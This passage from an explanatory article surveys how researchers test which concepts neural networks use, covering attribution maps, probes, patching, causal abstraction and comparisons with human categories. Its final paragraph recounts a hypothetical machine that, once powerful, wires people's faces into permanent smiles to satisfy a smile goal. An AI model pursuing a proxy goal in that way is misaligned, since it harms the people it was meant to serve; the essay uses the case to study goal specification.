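| Horse and tag | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, states that it does not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses. In this example, LIME gives each patch a weight of 1/3 for "horse or tag" and 2/3 for "horse and tag", but a map that colours patches relative to the highest weight would look the same for both. The outputs LIME collects for the four altered pictures distinguish the classifiers perfectly, but LIME discards that information when it reduces the outputs to one number per patch.

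Real pictures make the problem worse, because the same pixels carry many features. If a map highlights the mouth in a photograph of someone smiling, the network's concept could be "a living human smile", "anything smile-shaped" or "visible teeth". If it highlights a cat, the network could have used the outline or the fur. Some features have no particular location. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which LIME cannot explain by the presence or absence of any patch. The compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied would be just as hard to show on a map.

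Relations between objects are also hard to show on a map. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, trained two copies of a model on pictures of coloured shapes and questions such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. One copy learned to use the positions. The other was trained only on pictures in which every red square was in the position the question asked about, so it learned to count red squares. It was 100% accurate on such pictures and 49% accurate when there were red squares elsewhere. One attribution method placed about 44% of the importance on the relevant objects for both copies. Another placed more importance on those objects for the copy that ignored position (69%) than for the copy that used it (62%).

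A map of a test picture also cannot highlight something missing from the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. When they applied Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, to one of these mistakes, the map mainly highlighted the sheep.

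### Concepts and training examples

Defenders of attribution can draw on many maps instead of relying on one. Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped a classifier's maps by similarity, so that a person could inspect a few typical patterns instead of thousands of pictures. From these groups, they found that their neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips added to make pictures square. They had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 categories by hand. They confirmed it by changing how they filled the strips, which strongly affected the network's output.

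Other methods attribute an answer to concepts instead of pixels. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than maps did in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, but it can only test concepts that someone supplies, and it performed poorly on the blur. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for the concepts automatically. A language model writes a short description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture for a chosen category. The language model then revises the description to raise the score, and the process repeats. On the bird and celebrity-portrait collections used in earlier experiments, this method exposed shortcuts without access to the training data or the network's internal activity. A description such as "forest" can be more informative than a bright area on a map, but the search can only find features that the language model can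 describe and the generator can draw.

Bacha and George looked for the missing red square in the training data. They measured how similarly each training picture and the test picture would change the network's weights, to find the training pictures that most influenced the answer. They then calculated which pixels in those pictures the similarity depended on. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential pictures were sheep with red squares, and the important pixels were largely in the squares. A red square is conspicuous, so Clark and colleagues' objection might apply here too. However, the square's importance grew as the researchers added it to more training pictures and the network relied on it more, as it should if the method tracks the learned concept.

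Attribution may also be useful for correcting a model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods when data were scarce and the shortcut was almost always present, including in the data used to choose settings. The three based on explanation techniques generally did better than the other two, group DRO and retraining the last layer. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped develop. It makes small changes to a picture until the network's answer flips, then adds such pictures to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. Its success is therefore stronger evidence that changing inputs is useful than that reading attribution maps is. The other four methods needed to know which training pictures contained the shortcut,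 and grouping attribution maps often failed to identify those pictures when the features were complex or very few pictures broke the pattern.

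## Can probes and interventions show which concept a model uses?

An attribution map scores parts of a picture, but the viewer has to guess the concept. A probe tests whether a network's internal activity carries information about a concept chosen in advance. Several experiments in earlier sections relied on probes, but a probe's accuracy is harder to interpret than it seems.

### Training a probe

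Suppose researchers want to know whether an image network represents horses. They run pictures with and without horses through the network and record the activity z of one layer for each picture. The network itself stays fixed. A linear probe gives every unit in the layer a weight and answers "horse" when

v · z + b > 0,

where v is the list of weights, b is a constant, and v · z is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts v and b until the probe separates the two sets of pictures. With only two units, v = (2, −1) and b = −1, a picture with activity (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the probe answers "horse". A picture with activity (1, 2) scores −1, so it answers "no horse".

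The weights also define a concept activation vector, a direction in the space of possible activity. The TCAV method uses such vectors to test a model's response to a named concept.

A probe's high accuracy on held-out pictures shows that a weighted sum of the layer's activity separates pictures with horses from pictures without. In the formula f(x) = g(r(x)), this is evidence about the representation r. The decision rule g might not use this difference, and the difference might reflect something that is only correlated with horses.

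### Information that a network leaves unused

A probe can also learn some of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. If a representation keeps every detail of the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with probes trained to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers. They also trained probes to predict random tags, giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed tag, so that "cat" might always be tag 7. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

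| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predicted parts of speech about equally well, but the large nonlinear one could memorise almost anything. The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may just reflect that the word is easier to identify from it.

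*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks give each word the same tag in every sentence, which removes the ambiguity of real language and may make the task rather trivial. Even a perfect control would show only how much the probe had memorised, not whether the language model uses parts of speech for anything.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the representation and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. The simplest way to remove it is to subtract from z its component along the probe's direction, so that the probe can no longer tell the two classes apart. If the model then predicts words just as well, it probably did not need the property. In the language model BERT, a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the task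 depended on that property.

Probes can still detect information that a vision-language model no longer uses. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, showed Qwen3-VL simple diagrams of five coloured shapes joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter, and asked questions such as which shape was labelled A. They found the image positions where probes could detect the answer and replaced the model's activity there with its average over all the diagrams. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions.

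Replacing the readable positions late in the vision encoder lowered accuracy on node shape by 55.7 points more than replacing random ones. The difference was 52.0 points at the start of the language model and 10.4 in the middle. It was zero near the end, although probes could still read the shape from the image positions. By then, the model had probably copied the relevant information to the positions of the words in the question.

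Removing one concept at a time can miss a concept that the model uses. If a picture contains both a horse and a photographer's tag, the horse classifier that accepts either one gives the same answer when researchers erase only the horse or only the tag. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore look for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes an answer, and the smallest sets that preserve it when all other concepts in a chosen vocabulary are removed. The "horse or tag" classifier changes its answer only when both concepts are removed, while a "horse and tag" classifier changes its answer when either is removed. This distinguishes the two classifiers, to which integrated gradients gave identical scores.

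In some of Canizales and colleagues' examples, keeping the concept "harbour" was enough to preserve the answer "ship", and keeping "forest" was enough for "deer". This suggests that the model relies on backgrounds, but they note that erasing one concept can also alter others. If the vectors for "harbour" and "ship" overlap, keeping "harbour" also keeps part of "ship".

### Probes that learn the wrong concept

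A probe is itself a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it can learn a shortcut like any other. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this by training probes for concepts that were absent from their training pictures. They used the image network ResNet-50 and this procedure:

1. Train an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse" on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
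2. Run the probe on more pictures without horses until it has wrongly answered "horse" for 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe to separate those 50 mistakes from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on new pictures, half of which contain horses.

Across 148 concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes that had never been given an example of the concept averaged 74% (guessing would give 50%). The two probes' directions for each concept were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). For comparison, the ordinary probes' directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44.

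Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. The 74% shows that a probe can be accurate without having found the right concept. The similarity is weaker evidence, because the researchers used the first probe to select the second one's training pictures. If the first probe had learned something about the shape of a horse, it might have mistaken cows for horses, and the second probe could have learned that shape from the cow pictures.

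Yoshida and colleagues found that a probe trained to report the colour of node A reached 100% accuracy at some positions by reporting whatever colour was there, whether or not the node was A. They added an equal number of diagrams with no node A, labelled "none", so that the probe had to find node A before reporting its colour. Someone had to notice that the original labels allowed this shortcut, just as someone has to think of labelling a smiley face "not a smile". Zhou's excavator probe, which failed on unedited photographs, may have had a similar problem.

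### Matched pairs of inputs

Researchers can avoid choosing a probe by changing the input and observing the answer. The cleanest test uses two inputs that differ in only one feature, so that feature must cause any change in the answer. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated both the search for suspicious features and the editing of inputs.

Their main test case is the task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" can serve as a shortcut. A matched pair could start with "The shop closes at noon on Sundays" and "The shop never opens on Sunday afternoons". Changing the second sentence to "The shop is shut on Sunday afternoons" removes "never" but leaves the correct answer the same. The method has five steps:

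1. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any input.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns associated with a label in one part of the training data, provided that the association recurs in another part.
3. A screening test checks whether the classifier gives that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
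4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the correct answer has not changed.
5. The researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls between the original and the edited version.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. Three patterns associated with contradiction affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa. In the data, the odds of contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but the test did not show that either model relied on this pattern. A strong association between a pattern and a label in the training data therefore does not show that a model uses the pattern.

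Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 word patterns in film reviews, all strongly associated with positive or negative labels. None had a significant effect on the classifier. We would expect this if each edit replaced one word of praise with another and the classifier responded to praise in general.

The edits are not perfectly matched. When the researchers checked 100 of them, 94 kept the correct answer. Removing "never" can also change a sentence's length or tone, and GPT-4o often removed several patterns from one example at once, so the measured effect may overstate each pattern's influence. The search also cannot find shortcuts that are hard to write as a line of code, such as topic or style.

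The patterns were still useful for correcting a model. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to form balanced groups of online comments, then retrained the last layer of a BERT model that detects toxic comments. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly higher than the accuracy Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with groups labelled by hand.

### Copying activity between runs

Patching, also called an interchange intervention, changes one part of a network's internal activity, whereas editing the input changes everything the network computes from it. Researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record part of its activity. They then run the network on another input, the base, replace the same part of its activity with the recorded values, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes, that part of the activity affects the output.

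A small hypothetical smile detector shows how patching can separate two concepts that agree on every ordinary input. One internal unit, m, is 1 when the picture shows an upturned mouth, and another, h, is 1 when it shows a human face. The ordinary inputs are human smiles, human frowns and boats. In the last row of the table, the input is a human smile, but researchers have replaced the value of h with its value from a run on a boat.

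| Run | m | h | Output if the rule is "m and h" | Output if the rule is "m" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human smile | 1 | 1 | smile | smile |
| Human frown | 0 | 1 | not a smile | not a smile |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | not a smile | not a smile |
| Human smile with h from a boat | 1 | 0 | not a smile | smile |

h could be decoded perfectly from both networks with a probe, and no test on ordinary pictures would distinguish them. Patching distinguishes them because it creates a combination of internal values that no ordinary picture produces, and the researchers could do this without having a picture of a smiley face or even thinking of one.

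Real networks seldom keep each property in its own unit. Suppose the two units instead hold m + h and m − h. A human smile then produces (2, 0) and a boat produces (0, 0). Copying the first unit from the boat into the smile gives (0, 0), which is the boat's full activity, so the patch doesn't isolate the effect of h. To change only h, the researchers have to convert the units back into m and h, set h to 0, and convert the result back into unit activities, which gives (1, 1). Distributed alignment search learns such a conversion from examples, adjusting it until patching has the effects that the researchers' hypothesis predicts.

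### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends patching to test a hypothesis about a whole computation. Researchers write down an algorithm with named intermediate steps and specify which of the model's internal activity corresponds to each step. They then make the same substitutions in the algorithm and the model and check whether the outputs agree.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm decides whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two decisions. For the base input A A, B C and the source input D E, F F, the answer is no, because only one pair matches in each. If the algorithm's decision about the right pair is copied from the source to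 the base, both pairs in the base count as matching and its answer becomes yes.

If a network works the same way, copying the corresponding activity should change its answer from no to yes. The change could not come from copying the source's final answer, since that was also no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such substitutions for which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network matched this algorithm, but only after they rotated its activity, which mixes the units much as the conversion above does.

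A rotation is a very limited kind of conversion. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any reversible conversion, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital pictures are.
- Every input produces different activity in each layer.
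- Some activity in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, suitably ordered, to hold the algorithm's steps.

This is because the activity then identifies the input completely, so an unrestricted conversion can look up what the algorithm would do with that input and produce activity that leads to the required output. The conversion itself carries out the algorithm, much as a large probe can learn a task by itself.

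This also happened in practice, on the task of completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible nonlinear conversion, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task. With linear conversions, the match was close to perfect only for a fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model's performance did.

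Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the conversion lets researchers control the output as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, so researchers must restrict the conversion to one that suits how the network works. Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply, because the match failed when the test sentences contained none of the names used to train the conversion. Geiger and colleagues also cite work that used only linear conversions and successfully predicted how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

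The restriction forces researchers to assume something about how the network stores information before they test what it stores. Some small networks store sequences nonlinearly, so a linear search can miss information that is present. Allowing more flexible conversions would reduce that risk but increase the risk that the conversion itself creates the information researchers find. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

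### A feature that the model does not use

Even linear conversions can make a model convincingly match an algorithm it does not follow. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary rule of English in which sentences about a man take a singular verb and sentences about a woman take a plural one. No competent language model follows this rule. But a model may have one direction, d, along which its activity differs between sentences about men and sentences about women, and another, s, along which high activity makes the next verb plural.

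Suppose that d is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", that s is 0 for both, and that the verb becomes plural when s exceeds 0.5. Suppose also that the conversion uses the coordinates p = d + s and q = d − s, which are both −1 for the man and both 1 for the woman. Copying p from the woman's run into the man's gives p = 1 and q = −1, which converts back to d = 0 and s = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Patching therefore seems to show that gender controls the verb, although the model never used d to choose a verb. The verb changed because the conversion mixes d and s, so replacing p alone changed s.

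The researchers found such a feature in the language model Pythia-1B, using a conversion only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Nobody believes the rule in this case, so the result misled no one. Addition in Llama 3.1 8B was more worrying, because other researchers had suggested that the model might represent whether to carry a one. Using the conversion, the researchers found activity that seemed to represent this. If so, copying that activity from 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Substitutions of this kind worked well.

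But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The activity could control the answer, but the model could apparently add without it. Networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so the small drop is strong evidence but not proof.

Patching and deletion therefore test different things, and each can reveal a mistake that the other misses. Sutter and colleagues also mapped the outputs produced by different combinations of the two dimensions. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in number, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the right verb. For the two spurious features, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

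### Which inputs the result covers

A successful patch shows that changing a particular part of the network's activity changes the output as predicted for the inputs tested. If deleting that activity also has the expected effect, and the predictions hold on inputs not used to find the conversion, researchers have good evidence that the network uses that activity to answer. They still have to find out what the activity represents on other inputs.

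In the smile detector, patching could show that the rule is "m and h". But researchers called h "human face" because it is 1 for smiles and frowns and 0 for boats. The variable might equally mean "anything with two eyes above a mouth". If so, a molecular smiley also sets h to 1, and the detector accepts it. So patching can identify the decision rule and still leave the concept behind h as uncertain as the concept of a smile was.

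Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about a child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child has a general idea of sameness, the same procedure should work for pairs of arrows. If it fails on arrows, the internal state that researchers labelled "same" represented sameness only for a limited range of objects.

Errors within the tested range bring back Fodor's disjunction problem. If a network matches the algorithm for comparing pairs except that it treats one pair of different shapes as the same, "the same, or this particular pair" fits the intervention results better than "the same". Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons, both from outside the patching experiment, why "the same" may still explain more. Simpler algorithms tend to predict new behaviour better, and a larger system might treat the odd answer as an error and correct it.

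## Do models draw category boundaries where people do?

Nobody can write down the exact rule for an everyday category such as "smile" or "cat", so researchers often judge a model by comparing its answers with people's. But people's ability to tell things apart does not determine where they draw category boundaries either. Colour is the best-studied example.

### Colours that everyone can tell apart

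Between 1976 and 1980, the World Color Survey collected colour names from about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* reports that each speaker saw 330 coloured chips one at a time, in a fixed random order, and named each with a basic colour term.

Some languages divide these colours very differently from English. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has one category that covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, and another that covers parts of green, yellow and orange, according to *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*

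*The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes a memory test that compared English and Berinmo speakers. Participants briefly saw a colour, then had to pick it out when it was shown beside a different one. English speakers did better when one colour was green and the other blue than when both had the same name. Berinmo speakers did better when the colours belonged to different Berinmo categories, but not when they belonged to different English ones.

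Direct measurements suggest that language does not change which colours people can tell apart. Christoph Witzel and Karl Gegenfurtner measured the smallest difference that people could detect at points around a circle of hues. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports that these thresholds did not correlate with the boundaries between colour categories. *Language and Color Perception* reports that English and Korean speakers had the same thresholds, but only Korean speakers showed an advantage at boundaries that exist only in Korean. It also reports that Russian speakers, who have separate words for light and dark blue, were quicker to distinguish blues with different names. A simultaneous verbal task disrupted this advantage, but a spatial task did not. People therefore seem to use colour names to help them do the task.

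Researchers disagree about how freely languages can place colour boundaries. In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued from a study of 20 languages that there are eleven universal basic colour categories. They found that the borders tend to fall in roughly the same areas, even though languages have different numbers of colour terms. Later statistical analyses of the World Color Survey also support universal constraints on colour naming. But some languages, such as Berinmo, have categories that cut across the English ones. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (Lindsey, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports that Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania agreed little about the names of most colours and left many unnamed, yet the categories found in other languages appeared in rudimentary form across the community. Universal constraints could therefore work like an inductive bias,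 making some boundaries more likely without selecting one for every language.

### Monkeys with human-like colour vision

Macaques have almost the same colour vision as people but no language. *The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether four macaques shared any colour categories. A monkey saw one of 64 colours, waited less than a second, and then chose between four colours, one of which was an exact match. It received a reward only for choosing the match. The monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

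The experiment relied on the monkeys' mistakes. If a monkey has a category centred on teal, it should mistake a bluish teal for pure teal more often than the reverse. Mistakes can also cluster around teal if the teals among the 64 colours are closer together than the rest, but then the monkey should confuse two neighbouring colours equally often in both directions.

Garside and colleagues found that uneven spacing between the colours fitted the monkeys' data better than shared categories did, although a standard analysis had seemed to show two shared categories, peach and teal. Human results from similar tasks showed signs of both uneven spacing and shared categories. One monkey had its own category, pea green, so the method could detect categories and monkeys could form them. That monkey also had a small brain lesion affecting part of its field of view, though the experimenters showed the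 colours outside that part.

The study suggests that similar colour vision does not produce the same categories. Language is a plausible reason why people share colour categories, but people and macaques also differ in other ways. Results from other species are mixed. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* reports that pigeons trained to match colours to one of three samples switched between samples at much the same hues even after different training.

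Mistakes can also show that an animal is using a shortcut when it seems to have learned the intended category. In 1988, D'Amato and Van Sant reported training capuchin monkeys to pick out pictures containing people. The monkeys also did well on new pictures, but their errors suggested that they were partly using other cues, such as red patches.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared the errors of image networks with those of people. Their measure, error consistency, shows whether two classifiers fail on the same pictures more often than chance would predict. If the classifiers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make their errors independently, the expected share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong is

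c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose a person and a network each misclassify 20 of 100 pictures. By chance they would share about four errors and both be right on about 64 pictures, so their expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.68. If they actually share 12 errors, both are right on 72 pictures, and their observed agreement, c_obs, is 0.84. Then κ = 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. κ is 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures.

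On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, agreement beyond chance (κ) averaged 0.331 between pairs of people. Between ResNet-50 and people, it was 0.068. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. Agreement between two networks is therefore weak evidence that either classifies as people do.

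Newer models score higher. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested OpenCLIP, which learned to match pictures with text, in 17 experiments with distorted pictures, sketches, silhouettes and other unusual images. They compared it with published results for Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had adapted to classify pictures.

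| Classifier | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Imagen may make human-like errors because it shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Some researchers had suggested that the cause was learning to generate pictures, but shrinking or blurring OpenCLIP's input was enough to raise its score above Imagen's. The people in these experiments saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to take in all its detail. Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur that gave the best score, but a filter based on separate measurements of human eyesight did almost as well (0.365).

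OpenCLIP therefore classified more like people when it could discriminate less. Some of the original mismatch probably arose because the model used detail that the participants never saw, so a low κ does not by itself show that a model has a different concept.

Error consistency also depends on accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 75% of pictures and a model on 95%, and the person gets every picture wrong that the model does. They agree on 80% of pictures and c_exp is 0.725, so κ is only 0.27. No model with that accuracy could score higher with this person. The measure also ignores what the wrong answers were. If a person calls a cat a dog and a model calls it a truck, they count as agreeing.

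Small differences in κ may mean little, because a few pictures can change it considerably. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the scores of 52 models with margins of error. People still agreed more with one another than with the models, but most of the differences between models were too small to rank them. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier, but many of the human experiments had only a few hundred per condition.

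### Does learning to generate pictures help?

Imagen and OpenCLIP differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the training goal. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* isolates it by using one network design and varying only the training goal. Discriminative training teaches a network which label goes with a picture, while generative training teaches it which pictures are likely to occur. The researchers trained 11 versions, with the weight on the generative goal ranging from 0 to 1, and compared them with people on six tests.

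A mixture came closest to people on every test, but the best weight depended on the test. A weight of 0.3 was best for using the parts of a picture that people had marked as informative, and 0.8 was best for reproducing people's uncertainty about labels. The best weight for error consistency was between these two, but even the best version scored below Imagen.

The poor results at a weight of 1 are expected on classification tests, since that version never learned to classify. Adding some generative training to ordinary classification training helped, which is more informative. But no mixture was best on all six tests, so a model can become more human-like in one respect and less so in another.

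### Which things belong together

A model might distinguish pictures of dogs from pictures of fish as people do, yet not group dogs and fish together as animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tested this by asking people to choose the odd one out of three pictures. For a model, the odd one out was the picture outside the pair it represented as most similar.

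The pictures came in three kinds of sets. Coarse sets contained broadly different things, fine sets contained things from one category, and boundary sets tested where one category ended and another began. The table shows how often models gave the majority human answer, before and after further training on human-like judgments. Random guessing would match that answer 33% of the time.

| Kind of set | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
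|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models were already good at category boundaries, but one trained to classify pictures did hardly better than guessing on the coarse sets. It represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, apparently because they had similar texture, colour or background.

To correct this, the researchers first adjusted a "teacher" model to imitate human odd-one-out choices. They then trained the other models on the teacher's judgments of many ImageNet pictures. Afterwards, the lizards were closer to other animals. On the coarse sets, the models matched the majority answer more often than people matched one another, which is possible because individuals often disagree with the majority.

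These judgments concern the representation r, and a decision rule g can still draw a boundary in the wrong place. But they are relevant to Shane Legg's suggestion that better abstractions would make the intended concept easier to learn. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave models one labelled example of each category, the further training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also made all the models more accurate on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. Organising a representation more as people do therefore seems to make a model more likely to use people's categories, but doesn't guarantee it.

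### Robins and penguins

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 40 language models represent such differences. It used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was.

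The researchers grouped the items by the similarity of the models' embeddings, or internal representations, and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times larger.

Models matched people less well on typicality than on category boundaries. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird". The rank correlation between these similarities and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models designed to generate text. They conclude that models draw broad category boundaries much as people do but miss the structure within categories.

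The evidence for the second half of this conclusion is fairly weak. The main typicality test used embeddings from the input layer, before the model does most of its processing, and measured typicality as similarity to the category name. A model could store typicality differently and still give human-like answers when asked how typical a penguin is. The test also required access to embeddings, so it left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

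Shani and colleagues also found that groups made from the models' embeddings were more compact than human categories, and took this as a sign that models favour statistical efficiency over rich meaning. But the grouping method minimises the spread of embeddings within each group, and the researchers counted a smaller spread as more efficient, which put human categories at a disadvantage.

### Is there one human concept to match?

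A model often has no single human answer to match. People agreed on only 62% of the coarse odd-one-out sets. A model trained on English colour names could match English speakers perfectly and still disagree with Berinmo speakers. Hibbard allowed for this by claiming only that a machine rewarded for agreement would classify as people do where people agree with one another.

Ordinary training labels often omit disagreement between people. If seven of ten people call a blurry picture a cat and three call it a dog, a dataset may record only "cat". A model then counts as correct whether it gives "cat" a probability of 99% or 70%.

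*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* uses a set of pictures called CIFAR-10H, which keeps the full range of people's answers. The score is the cross-entropy,

−Σ p(label) × ln q(label),

where p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the model's probability for it. Lower is better. For the blurry picture, the model that says 70% cat and 30% dog scores 0.61, while the one that says 99% cat and 1% dog scores 1.39. Across the real pictures, separate groups of people scored 0.55 against one another. Networks with purely discriminative training usually found the most common label but understated people's uncertainty.

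People can disagree about how to classify something for different reasons. With the blurry picture, they may share a concept of a cat but lack the information to apply it. If so, a sharper photograph would settle the matter. In one of the 1970s experiments that Shani and colleagues used, people rated how certain they were that various things belonged to a category, and they were unsure whether a sticking plaster was clothing. A sharper photograph would not help them, because they already know what a plaster is but have no settled boundary for "clothing".

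### Cases that nobody has had to decide

New kinds of things can make a category's boundary unsettled, even if everyone agreed about the old kinds. But a model can also miss a boundary that is settled. Suppose a model learns "living person" and "dead person" from labelled pictures of ancient Greeks, and then classifies a corpse as living because its eyes are open. The people who supplied the labels would have called this a mistake, and so would people today.

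Suppose the model has to classify a patient on life support, such as Terri Schiavo. The Greek labels do not settle her case, and people today may disagree about it even when they know all the medical facts. If the model gives a confident answer, we cannot tell whether it is right by comparing it with the training labels. If a court or a change in public opinion later settles the question, the same answer may become right or wrong even though the model has not changed.

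People can agree on how to classify something they have never seen. Nobody has ever seen a molecular smiley face, but Hibbard was probably right that almost everyone would say it is not a human. A model that classified it as human would be wrong by a standard people already share, even if no training label expressed that standard. One way to test whether people share a standard for a new case is to describe it to many of them separately and see whether they agree, and whether more information or discussion brings them closer to agreement.

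*Magical Categories* gives reasons designers might overlook unsettled cases. People draw on many values without noticing when they judge an unfamiliar case, so the answer can seem to follow directly from the word. They also never imagine most possible borderline cases, so they never discover which other considerations would affect their judgment.

The essay also describes a machine that has learned exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it wires people's faces into permanent smiles. Comparing its classifications with Hibbard's would reveal no error, because the mistake was to make smiles the machine's goal.
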